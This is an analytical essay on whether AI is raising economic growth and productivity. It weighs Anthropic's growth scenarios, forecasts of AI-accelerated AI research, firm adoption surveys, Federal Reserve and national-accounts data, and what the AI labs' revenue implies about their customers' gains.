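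The owners of capital could buy more, and building the new data centers would create a lot of demand while it lasted. Governments could also tax capital and give the money to workers, who would probably spend more of it than the owners would. So weak demand wouldn't necessarily prevent fast growth, but the scenario does require someone to spend the money quickly, which is an assumption built into the model.

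Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, objects more broadly in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that Anthropic's scenarios and similar studies examine how much more AI lets people produce, but not what people will want. An hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to pay for in the mid-19th century and less than half a second in the late 20th. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of the British economy today, because people spend the savings on other things.

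This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. It is stronger evidence that AI's share of the economy will shrink than that growth will be slow, since cheap electricity also made many other industries possible. The model already includes part of the effect by setting the elasticity of substitution at 0.5.

Some other factors the model omits could make growth faster. It doesn't include robots that take over physical work, and it allows AI to speed up research only slightly. It also leaves out financial crises, changes in government policy and catastrophic risks from AI itself.

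### Ten times richer in fifteen years

The extreme scenario's 15.4% is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 16.6% a year. Moll and Imas point out that this would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. They suggest first deciding how much richer people could plausibly be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Even becoming twice as rich in that time would require growth of only 4.7% a year.

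They call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, so their objection isn't about what AI will be able to do. They also accept that a textbook model can produce explosive growth. Normally, each additional machine adds less because there aren't enough workers to use it. If machines can replace the workers, investment no longer runs into that limit.

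They argue that double-digit growth in the next 10–15 years would require all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates. Spending doesn't shift to personal services, messy jobs or scarce physical resources.
- Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks and other AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the gain.
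- AI automates research, which makes technology improve explosively.

Judging by Anthropic's model, a single year of such growth might not require all of these. Growth reaches 15.4% in the extreme scenario, even though AI does only 30% of tasks and barely speeds up general research. But the model assumes that the output finds buyers and that no cyber disaster occurs. The scenario's rapid improvement in AI would also probably require automated AI research.

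Sustaining that growth for 15 years is much harder. Extending the model beyond 2030 gives only a rough guide. Suppose AI does all cognitive work within 15 years, with a 55% cost saving, and everyone it replaces finds other work. The economy would then be about 3.3 to 5.5 times its present size, depending on how easily firms could get more capital. That is growth of 8–12% a year. If AI did all cognitive work for free, the economy would be at most about 9.5 times its present size, so in this model tenfold growth in 15 years would also require robots or much faster research.

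Complete automation of office work could therefore be enough for growth of around 10% a year, but only on a schedule that Moll and Imas consider very unlikely. Their own baseline of 4–5% is close to the substantial scenario.

In the most direct response to Moll's view, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho in August 2026, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they should take the bet if they think the chance is above 20%, so even they may think such growth is less likely than not.

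A year earlier, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) was more optimistic. It found that GATE, a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, produced a surge in growth more easily than expected. But this doesn't answer Moll and Imas, who agree that models can produce explosive growth but doubt that the models' assumptions will hold.

### If AI automates AI research

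People who expect explosive growth usually expect AI to speed up its own development, which is also the business plan in Anthropic's S-1. If AI became better than the best human researchers, a lab could run many copies of it and use them in other sciences, including robotics. AI could then remove some of the physical bottlenecks to growth.

If AI quickly became able to do whole tasks alone and design its own successors, we could infer little about the economy of the 2030s from past trials. A 2025 trial of an AI assistant measures how much the assistant helped people with a task that AI couldn't yet complete alone.

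There is now evidence that the first step has begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

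Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that scenario.

Speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold would require more than a 1.7-fold speedup in the researchers' work, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each, researchers with the same computing power would have to become 2.9 times as productive.

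All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless AI companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods gave somewhat different dates for the superhuman researcher:

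| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of research tasks Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on information about one company. The group's forecasts have also changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. They now say METR's report was the biggest single reason their forecasts changed.

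The forecast based on staff reports deserves the least weight. METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall progress is better evidence, since it compares recent models' performance with an earlier trend. But the estimate's range is wide. If progress were 1.3 times as fast as the earlier trend, and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

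### Computing power, experiments and factories

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that the speedup could soon become much larger. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, though Anthropic redacted parts of the report.

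A bottleneck could still appear. Under the square-root assumption, if AI made researchers ten times as productive but a lab had the same number of chips, progress would be only about 3.2 times as fast. The lab could use its chips more efficiently or buy more, but more chips require factories, power plants and time.

Other sciences involve more physical work, such as drug trials and tests of new materials. In Anthropic's growth model, research therefore benefits from AI only about as much as the rest of the economy does. Even in the extreme scenario, AI-assisted research improves the general stock of technology only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Several of their reviewers also thought AI could speed up technological progress more than it does in the model.

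Ideas also get harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues against explosive growth partly on the grounds that US research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. The parameters in Anthropic's model similarly imply that research effort would have to double about every 19 months for technology to improve by 15% a year in the long run.

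A lab could perhaps increase its number of AI researchers that quickly for some years. But research effort in the growth model also includes equipment and experiments, which are harder to increase. The case for sustained explosive growth therefore depends on whether AI can replace slow physical experiments with good predictions or build robots that run them faster, and a lab can double the speed at which it improves its AI models without showing that AI can do either.

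A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would make the extreme scenario's assumption about AI's abilities look cautious, but companies would still have to use AI for most of the tasks it can affect and raise the money for the equipment.

### How far the measurements are from the scenarios

Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and that people used it for 10% of the work involved, based on records of Claude use and surveys of firms. That means people did only 1.4% of all tasks with AI. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving gives the saving across all work:

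| | Share of tasks done with AI | Saving per task | Saving across all work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 26–36% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Modest, 2030 | 4% | 26% | 1% |
| Substantial, 2030 | 12% | 36% | 4% |
| Extreme, 2030 | 30% | 55% | 17% |

The scenarios assume time savings per task close to what researchers have measured. The substantial scenario requires a smaller saving than the 40% that Noy and Zhang found for writing in 2023. The extreme scenario, in which Anthropic's economists forecast the most growth, assumes 55%. That is above most trial results but well below the company's highest estimate of time savings, which was 80% and came from conversations with Claude.

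The share of tasks is much further from the levels these scenarios require. It would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years to reach the extreme scenario, doubling every nine or ten months, and would have to double about every 14 months to reach the substantial scenario.

The starting point may be too low, because the figure for AI's reach comes from late 2025 and leaves out tasks for which people rarely used Claude. Korean workers in Suh and Oh's survey reported time savings of 1.4% across all work in mid-2025, which is more than the modest scenario's figure for 2030. If their answers are roughly right and apply to the United States, that figure is too low. But even from 1.4%, the savings would have to grow twelvefold to match the extreme scenario.

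The extreme scenario also requires AI to do 90% of its tasks without a worker. In Anthropic's records, people delegate work in about half of conversations on Claude.ai and about three quarters of uses through the API. But delegating is easier than full automation, since someone may still have to check or correct the result.

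## What do firm and national data show so far?

Anthropic's growth scenarios depend mainly on how quickly people use AI for more of their work. Many American firms now use AI, but few use it heavily, and economists have so far found only small effects on national output per hour.

### How many firms use AI

Estimates of the share of US firms that use AI range from 19% to 78%, mainly because they count different things. The Census Bureau asks firms of every size whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, checks whether its customers pay for AI. In March 2026 the Census Bureau's figure was 18.9% and Ramp's was 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026*. The 78% figure comes from *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four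 countries.

| Who was counted | Date | Share using AI | What counts as use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms, Census Bureau | March 2026 | 18.9% | The firm reports using AI in the past two weeks |
| Ramp's customers | March 2026 | 50.4% | The firm pays for AI |
| Ramp's customers | August 2026 | 56.1% | The firm pays for AI |
| US executives, NBER | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% | An executive reports any current use |

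The Census figure is low partly because it weights every firm equally, so a barber who doesn't use AI counts as much as Walmart, and more than half of American employers have fewer than five workers. Ramp's customers are probably quicker to adopt new software than the average firm, which raises its figure, but its data leave out firms that use only free tools or the AI features in software they already had. The executives' definition is the loosest, since it counts a firm as using AI if one department is trying out a chatbot.

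### How much they use it

Most firms that pay for AI spend very little on it. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's data, the median adopter spends $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% of adopters is $7,401. Spending $12 per employee is enough to give three in five employees a $20 monthly subscription. The median firm in the top 1% spends about $89,000 a year per employee. Ramp also counts spending on computing power and on access to models through an API, so some of those top firms probably sell AI products themselves.

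Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced that its index would now track spending per employee, on the grounds that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". That claim is hard to reconcile with Ramp's own figure of 56%, unless many firms use AI without paying for it. Spending is still a better guide to productivity than whether a firm uses AI at all, but it has to be adjusted for prices. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, the average price of tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for, fell 41% between March and September, so the same budget bought about 70% more tokens.

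*Firm Data on AI* (2026), the working paper behind the NBER summary, found that executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

### What company records show

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, is the most careful study of pay and hours. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI should affect strongly, including accountants, programmers and teachers. Respondents reported saving about an hour a week. They then linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared how these changed for people who did and didn't use chatbots.

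"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found no significant effect from AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations it studied, and its confidence intervals ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, so at most a third of that saving reached them as higher pay.

The Danish records show pay and hours, but not what the workers produced. If a marketing department ran 3% more campaigns with the same staff and payroll, its productivity would rise without any change in recorded pay or hours. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence that chatbots hadn't changed pay or hours by 2024, but much weaker evidence that they hadn't changed output.

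*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) examines output by matching survey answers from more than 12,000 European and American firms to company accounts. More productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison would exaggerate its effect. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They estimate that adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4%, with no loss of jobs.

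This is some of the best evidence for a real gain at firms, but it rests on the assumption that an American counterpart's use of AI affects a European firm only through the firm's own use of AI. If some industries were growing faster on both sides of the Atlantic for other reasons, the estimated gain could include that growth. The survey's definition of AI also covers older kinds, such as systems that analyze large datasets. The researchers attribute the gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software. If they are right, much of the 4% may be a gain in labor productivity but not in total factor productivity (TFP).

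### What managers say

Executives are more positive when they talk about AI than when they estimate its effect on their results. In *Firm Data on AI*, more than 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The firms expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. Few executives would notice a gain of half a percent, so some firms that reported no effect may have had a small gain.

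The Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks got somewhat more optimistic answers from American executives. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. Executives reported gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services, and expected larger ones. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. That may be one reason executives perceive larger gains than researchers can measure, since a new product takes time to bring in revenue and its future sales are easy to overestimate.

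Statements to shareholders are weaker evidence than either survey. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), a July study of earnings calls, found that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements, even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. A company might once have credited the same improvement to "digital transformation" or given no specific cause. The number of mentions therefore reflects how executives explain productivity, and it could rise even if productivity didn't.

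In March 2026, Goldman Sachs economists found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but they did find gains of about 30% in two specific uses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*. Many controlled trials have found gains of similar size. Hulten's theorem predicts both findings if those two uses are a small part of all work.

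### The Federal Reserve staff paper

The most thorough official assessment is the paper by Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board. They review the data on investment, use, prices, jobs and productivity to see which of these AI has visibly affected, rather than estimating its contribution with a single model.

AI has clearly affected investment and prices. Spending on data centers has surged, along with the prices of inputs such as memory chips. Software has also become more expensive, perhaps partly because it now includes AI features. Together, these price increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation. The effects on jobs are small and mixed, and mostly limited to people early in their careers and a few narrow occupations.

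The case that AI has had a small effect on productivity is based largely on timing and on how little firms use AI. US productivity growth picked up in recent years, but most of the increase came before the current AI systems. When the Census Bureau first asked about AI, in September 2023, only 3.7% of firms said they used it to produce goods or services. Even now, most firms use it lightly or not at all. Economists have suggested several earlier causes for the pickup, including a wave of new businesses after 2020, labor shortages that pushed firms to automate, and workers moving to jobs that suited them better.

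The timing argument is convincing about how the pickup began but less so about why it continued, because the older causes could have faded while AI took their place. Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that AI was saving 0.4–0.5% of all work by mid-2026. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT came out, that is a little over 0.1 percentage points a year. Labor productivity growth has been about 1.1 points higher since 2022 than it was in 2013–2019, so by this rough calculation AI would explain about an eighth of the increase.

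The Korean survey by Suh and Oh gives a higher figure. It found that workers were saving an average of 1.4% of their time within two and a half years of ChatGPT's launch. If American workers saved as much and turned all of it into output, that would add almost 0.6 points a year, or half of the pickup. But Suh and Oh think workers mostly took the gain as leisure, so the true contribution is probably much closer to the lower figure.

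Carollo and colleagues think AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They think it will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

### Building AI and gaining from it

AI can raise GDP without making anyone more productive, because spending on building data centers counts toward GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimated how much of recent US output comes from this spending. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, to simulate what would have happened if data center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend, and compared the result with what actually happened.

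Spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. The above-trend portion reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of that portion, mostly as computers, and imports don't add to US GDP. That leaves a direct contribution of 0.3%. His full model also gives 0.3%, after allowing for extra spending by people who earn money from the boom and for higher interest rates that discourage other investment.

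| Compared with no AI boom, third quarter of 2026 | GDP | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data center building alone | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data center building and the rise in share prices | +0.6% | −0.3 points |

These are effects on the level of GDP that have accumulated since mid-2024, so the effect on annual growth is smaller. They could also reverse. If building returned to its trend and the share price gains vanished, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

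Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, according to Furman. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that weak housing investment has offset the upward pressure that data centers put on interest rates.

None of Furman's figures include productivity gains from using AI. He believes such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

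Demand from the boom could even make productivity look better than it is. In his simulation with higher share prices, GDP rises 0.6% while unemployment falls only 0.3 percentage points, which implies that output per worker rises by roughly 0.3%. Some of that increase may come from people working longer hours, which would not raise output per hour. The rest would count as labor productivity growth, even though it would come from firms keeping their staff and machines busier.

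*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines how the national accounts record AI investment and production. Under the usual accounting rules, a household's $20 subscription to an American chatbot counts as consumption and adds to GDP. A law firm's $1 million AI bill adds $1 million to the lab's output, but statisticians subtract the same amount from the law firm's output as a cost. GDP rises only if the law firm also sells more or saves on something else. A lab's sales to businesses therefore don't prove that the economy has gained, although the businesses presumably expect a gain.

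### The latest productivity figures

US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). A month later the government raised this to 4.9%, mainly because it had revised GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (Reuters, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, December 8, 2026).

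Growth over the four quarters was lower, at 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate. If the revision changed only the latest quarter, the yearly rate is now about 2.4%, just above the average since 1947. The quarterly rate was only 1.4% in the spring, and swings this large make it very hard to detect an AI effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

News outlets also disagree about how productivity relates to the weak job market. Reuters suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter even though the economy was growing quickly. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that a lack of hiring is holding productivity back. Both could be true if firms need fewer new workers, which leaves workers stuck in jobs that don't make the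 best use of them.

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, estimated in the Financial Times in February 2026 that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, roughly double the average of the previous decade. He argued that the country was starting to benefit from its investment in AI, one of the most optimistic readings of the data. Growth since then has been somewhat slower, even after the revision, but a single year is weak evidence for or against his argument.

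Comparisons between industries are more informative. The national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), have no line for AI, so Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated its effect indirectly from data on each industry in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*. In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs, but the result is less robust in an alternative model. They also associate AI with a shift toward younger workers, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the most exposed occupations. That disagreement is another reason for caution about the main model.

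The FRED Blog bases its case for an AI effect on rapid productivity growth in the information sector, which produces only about 5% of US output. By Hulten's theorem, a six-point rise in the sector's productivity growth would add 0.3 points to the national rate. The sector includes software companies, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI labs now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. A lab with huge sales and few employees raises the sector's output per hour even if its customers gain nothing. To separate the effect of the labs' own sales from their customers' gains, economists would have to remove the labs from the figures and see whether productivity growth had also sped up in the rest of the sector.

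### Investment that statisticians don't count

The best-known explanation for a hidden gain is the productivity J-curve, from a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a major technology have to retrain people, reorganize data and redesign their processes. National statistics count the hours people spend on this work but mostly don't count the work as output, even though it is an investment that will bring benefits for years.

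Suppose a firm's 100 workers each produce $100,000 of output a year. If five of them spend a year redesigning the business around AI, the firm's measured output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million and its productivity seems to fall by 5%, although the five have created something valuable. When they return to their usual work and the new process takes effect, measured output might rise to $11 million. The statistics first understate productivity growth because they omit the investment in the redesign. They later overstate it because they attribute the return on that investment to greater efficiency, so a graph of the error over time looks like a J.

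In growth rates, the amount by which the statistics understate TFP growth is approximately:

hidden investment's share of output × its growth rate − hidden capital's share of income × its growth rate

If hidden investment is 1% of output and grows by 50% in a year, and little hidden capital exists yet, official figures understate growth by about half a percentage point. If the investment later stops growing, while the capital it created earns 2% of income and is still growing by 20% a year, the figures overstate growth by 0.4 points. Hidden investment that stays at a constant, high level therefore doesn't keep making the figures understate growth. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than in the official figures if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software had been counted.

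There is some direct evidence of a J-curve with older AI. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in Census data that American manufacturers that adopted industrial AI became less productive at first, and that earlier adopters later did better. But recent national data don't look much like the initial dip of a J-curve, since labor productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The hidden investment may also be smaller this time. Most AI adopters rent their AI from outside providers, according to a column published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, on the executive survey by Baslandze and colleagues. These firms don't have to build the technology, though they still have to reorganize.

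Economists could confirm the explanation by finding the hidden work on training and redesign. For this work to hide half a percentage point of growth in one year, firms would have to move an additional 0.5% of American workers, about 800,000 people, into it. A survey of working time should be able to detect that. Firms that did more of this work would also have to outperform similar firms a few years later for the time to count as an investment.

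### Why electric motors took decades

The gain could take longer to appear if firms haven't yet made the changes that produce it. Rinehart made this point to the Senate using the history of factory electrification. The classic account of that history is the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first commercial power stations opened in 1882. By 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920.

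The larger gains came from reorganizing factories, which began when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most didn't want to tear down a profitable factory to do this, so they waited until it wore out. Productivity growth in manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

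Firms can adopt AI without constructing new buildings, and people have taken it up much faster than they did electricity. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that by late 2024 nearly 40% of US adults under 65 said they used AI tools, a faster uptake than for personal computers or the internet. But firms may still be slow to reorganize around AI, because reorganization depends on contracts, job descriptions and regulations that can last as long as a factory. The comparison with electricity also has a selection problem. Historians write about electricity because it eventually succeeded, but many technologies that were disappointing at first remained so.

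If this explanation is right, firms that started recently and built their processes around AI should be much more productive than similar firms that added AI to old processes. The gap should show up in sales or profits per worker, after allowing for what each firm spends on AI. If it hasn't appeared after several years, the history of the electric motor is probably a poor guide to AI's effects.

### Better quality and free services

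Some gains may already exist but not appear in the statistics because nobody pays more for them. If an accountant uses AI to catch more mistakes but charges the same fee, the work improves but measured output hardly changes.

Statisticians can also mistake better quality for inflation. Suppose a software company adds AI features worth $10 to its customers and raises its price from $100 to $110. If statisticians treat the new version as the same product, they record a 10% price rise and no extra output. This may explain part of the rise in software prices that Carollo and colleagues describe. Statisticians can also miss a drop in quality. If a company replaces its support staff with a chatbot that annoys customers, measured productivity goes up even though the service gets worse.

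The value of free services is easier to estimate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026, or about 0.5% of US GDP. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Researchers usually estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product for a month. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson had put it at $97 billion for 2024, so the increase since then is worth about 0.2% of GDP, which is meaningful but too small to hide a productivity boom. GDP also isn't supposed to include consumer surplus for any product, so adding it for AI alone would make the comparison unfair.

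After US productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, economists similarly argued that official statistics missed the benefits of smartphones and free websites. Syverson calculated in 2017 that the output lost to the slowdown was far larger than any plausible value of these services. The same argument about AI would be stronger if independent measures of quality, such as errors in tax returns or patients' recovery, improved most where people used AI most. Adjusting price indexes for those improvements would then raise measured growth in real output.

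### What heavy users could show

Light use is the simplest explanation, and the adoption data support it. If people do only 1.4% of all tasks with AI, even very large savings on those tasks would barely change the national figures. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) also said that a minimal effect on aggregate productivity was to be expected while adoption was still low.

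This explanation could be true even if statisticians have missed nothing. If it is true, output per hour should rise most at the firms that use AI most. Economists could test this by linking spending records such as Ramp's to company accounts, and comparing firms in the same industry that had been growing at the same rate before they adopted AI. They would have to leave out firms that resell AI, since those firms' spending on it rises automatically with their sales. Firms may also spend more on AI when business is already going well, so a better test would give some firms cheaper access at random.

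Whether firms that use AI heavily are more productive than similar light users matters most for the labs' larger claims. If they are far more productive, the small national effect mostly reflects how few firms use AI that heavily, and wider use should raise it. If they spend hundreds of times as much on AI per employee and produce little more, persuading other firms to use it as heavily would raise the labs' revenue without doing much for productivity.

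## How much productivity growth do the labs' revenue and valuations require?

A lab's revenue is indirect evidence of how much its customers gain from AI, because a customer that judges its own interests correctly gains at least as much as it pays. The minimum gain implied by Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue is tiny compared with the world economy, and it would stay small even if both labs met their targets for 2030.

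### What the labs earn and owe

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These figures are unaudited, and the latest audited accounts are for 2025. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it spent $5 billion on short-notice computing power, which costs much more than capacity under its multiyear contracts.

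Run-rate revenue, which scales up revenue from a recent period to a full year, is more current but less reliable. In its company profile *Anthropic*, the research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, up from $65 billion in July and $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. About $214 billion is for arrangements that are conditional or can still end early.

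These commitments are consistent with Anthropic's reported aim of nearly $200 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade. After the first year, the commitments come to roughly $110 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026. At that ratio, $110 billion of computing would correspond to about $230 billion of revenue. If revenue falls well short, Anthropic will still owe most of the money it has committed.

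Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on November 19, according to the Associated Press. The price was above the $70–78 range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. By December 4 the shares were trading about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune, making Anthropic worth about $2.2 trillion.

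OpenAI has published much less. Cofounder Greg Brockman told staff in August that its revenue run rate had reached $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). CNBC reported in February that OpenAI expected revenue of more than $280 billion in 2030 and planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by then.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
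|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $17.0 billion (third quarter of 2026) | About $5.7 billion (first quarter of 2026, reported) |
| Run-rate revenue | About $80 billion (October, estimated) | About $40 billion (August, reported) |
| Revenue aim for 2030 | Nearly $200 billion | More than $280 billion |
| Future spending on computing | $895 billion in commitments | About $600 billion planned by 2030 |
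| Value | About $2.2 trillion (December) | $852 billion (last known as of June) |

OpenAI's quarterly revenue comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites The Information, and its value from Fortune (2026).

The two companies' sales aren't fully comparable. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) explains that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, including the part the partner keeps. Nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept 20% of those sales, for example, Anthropic would receive about 10% less than it reports. The full amount is the right one for estimating customers' gains, since it is what customers pay.

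### From revenue to productivity

Value capture is the share of the benefit a product creates that its seller keeps as revenue. Suppose a law firm pays $25,000 a year for AI that saves it $50,000 of staff time. Value capture is 50%, so we could work backward from the $25,000 bill to the $50,000 gain:

gain to customers = revenue ÷ value capture

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so $200 billion of sales is 0.17% of it. If Anthropic captures half of the benefit, its customers have to gain $400 billion, or 0.33% of world output. This is a one-time rise in the level of output, and some of it has already happened. Raising sales from $80 billion to $200 billion in four years requires additional gains of only about 0.05% of world output a year.

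No one has measured the labs' value capture well. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude user who doesn't write code. If such a user saves an hour a week and an hour of their time costs the employer $50, the saving is about $217 a month and value capture is at most 35%. Value capture would be higher if the employee spent some of the saved hour relaxing.

The table shows how the required productivity gain changes with the share of value that AI companies capture. The last row relies on a guess that all other AI companies together sell slightly more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

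| Yearly revenue | Share of world output | Gain needed at 50% capture | At 25% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's aim, $200 billion | 0.17% | 0.33% | 0.67% | 1.7% |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's aims, $480 billion | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 4% |
| All AI companies, $1 trillion | 0.83% | 1.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

When a lab captures less of the value it creates, it earns less from that value, but its customers gain more for each dollar they pay. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators keep about 2% of the value of their innovations as profit. Labs should capture a larger share as revenue, because revenue also has to cover costs. But Nordhaus's estimate suggests that capturing 10% as revenue is more realistic than it looks.

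Anthropic sells mainly in richer countries, so the gain could be more concentrated than these world averages suggest. If all $200 billion came from American customers, they would have to gain about 1.2% of US output at 50% capture. That is less than the 1.6% that AI adds to US output in Anthropic's most modest growth scenario for 2030.

Total factor productivity (TFP) would rise by less. If Anthropic spends all of its $200 billion on chips, electricity and staff that could have produced something else, the world gains only the part of the benefit that customers keep. At 50% capture, TFP would rise by 0.17% instead of 0.33%.

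We can check this method against figures from mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that AI was then saving 0.4–0.5% of all work in the United States, which is worth roughly $90 billion a year in pay. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning revenue at a rate of about $105 billion a year. If half of it came from American customers, those customers were paying the labs almost 60% of the value of the time they saved.

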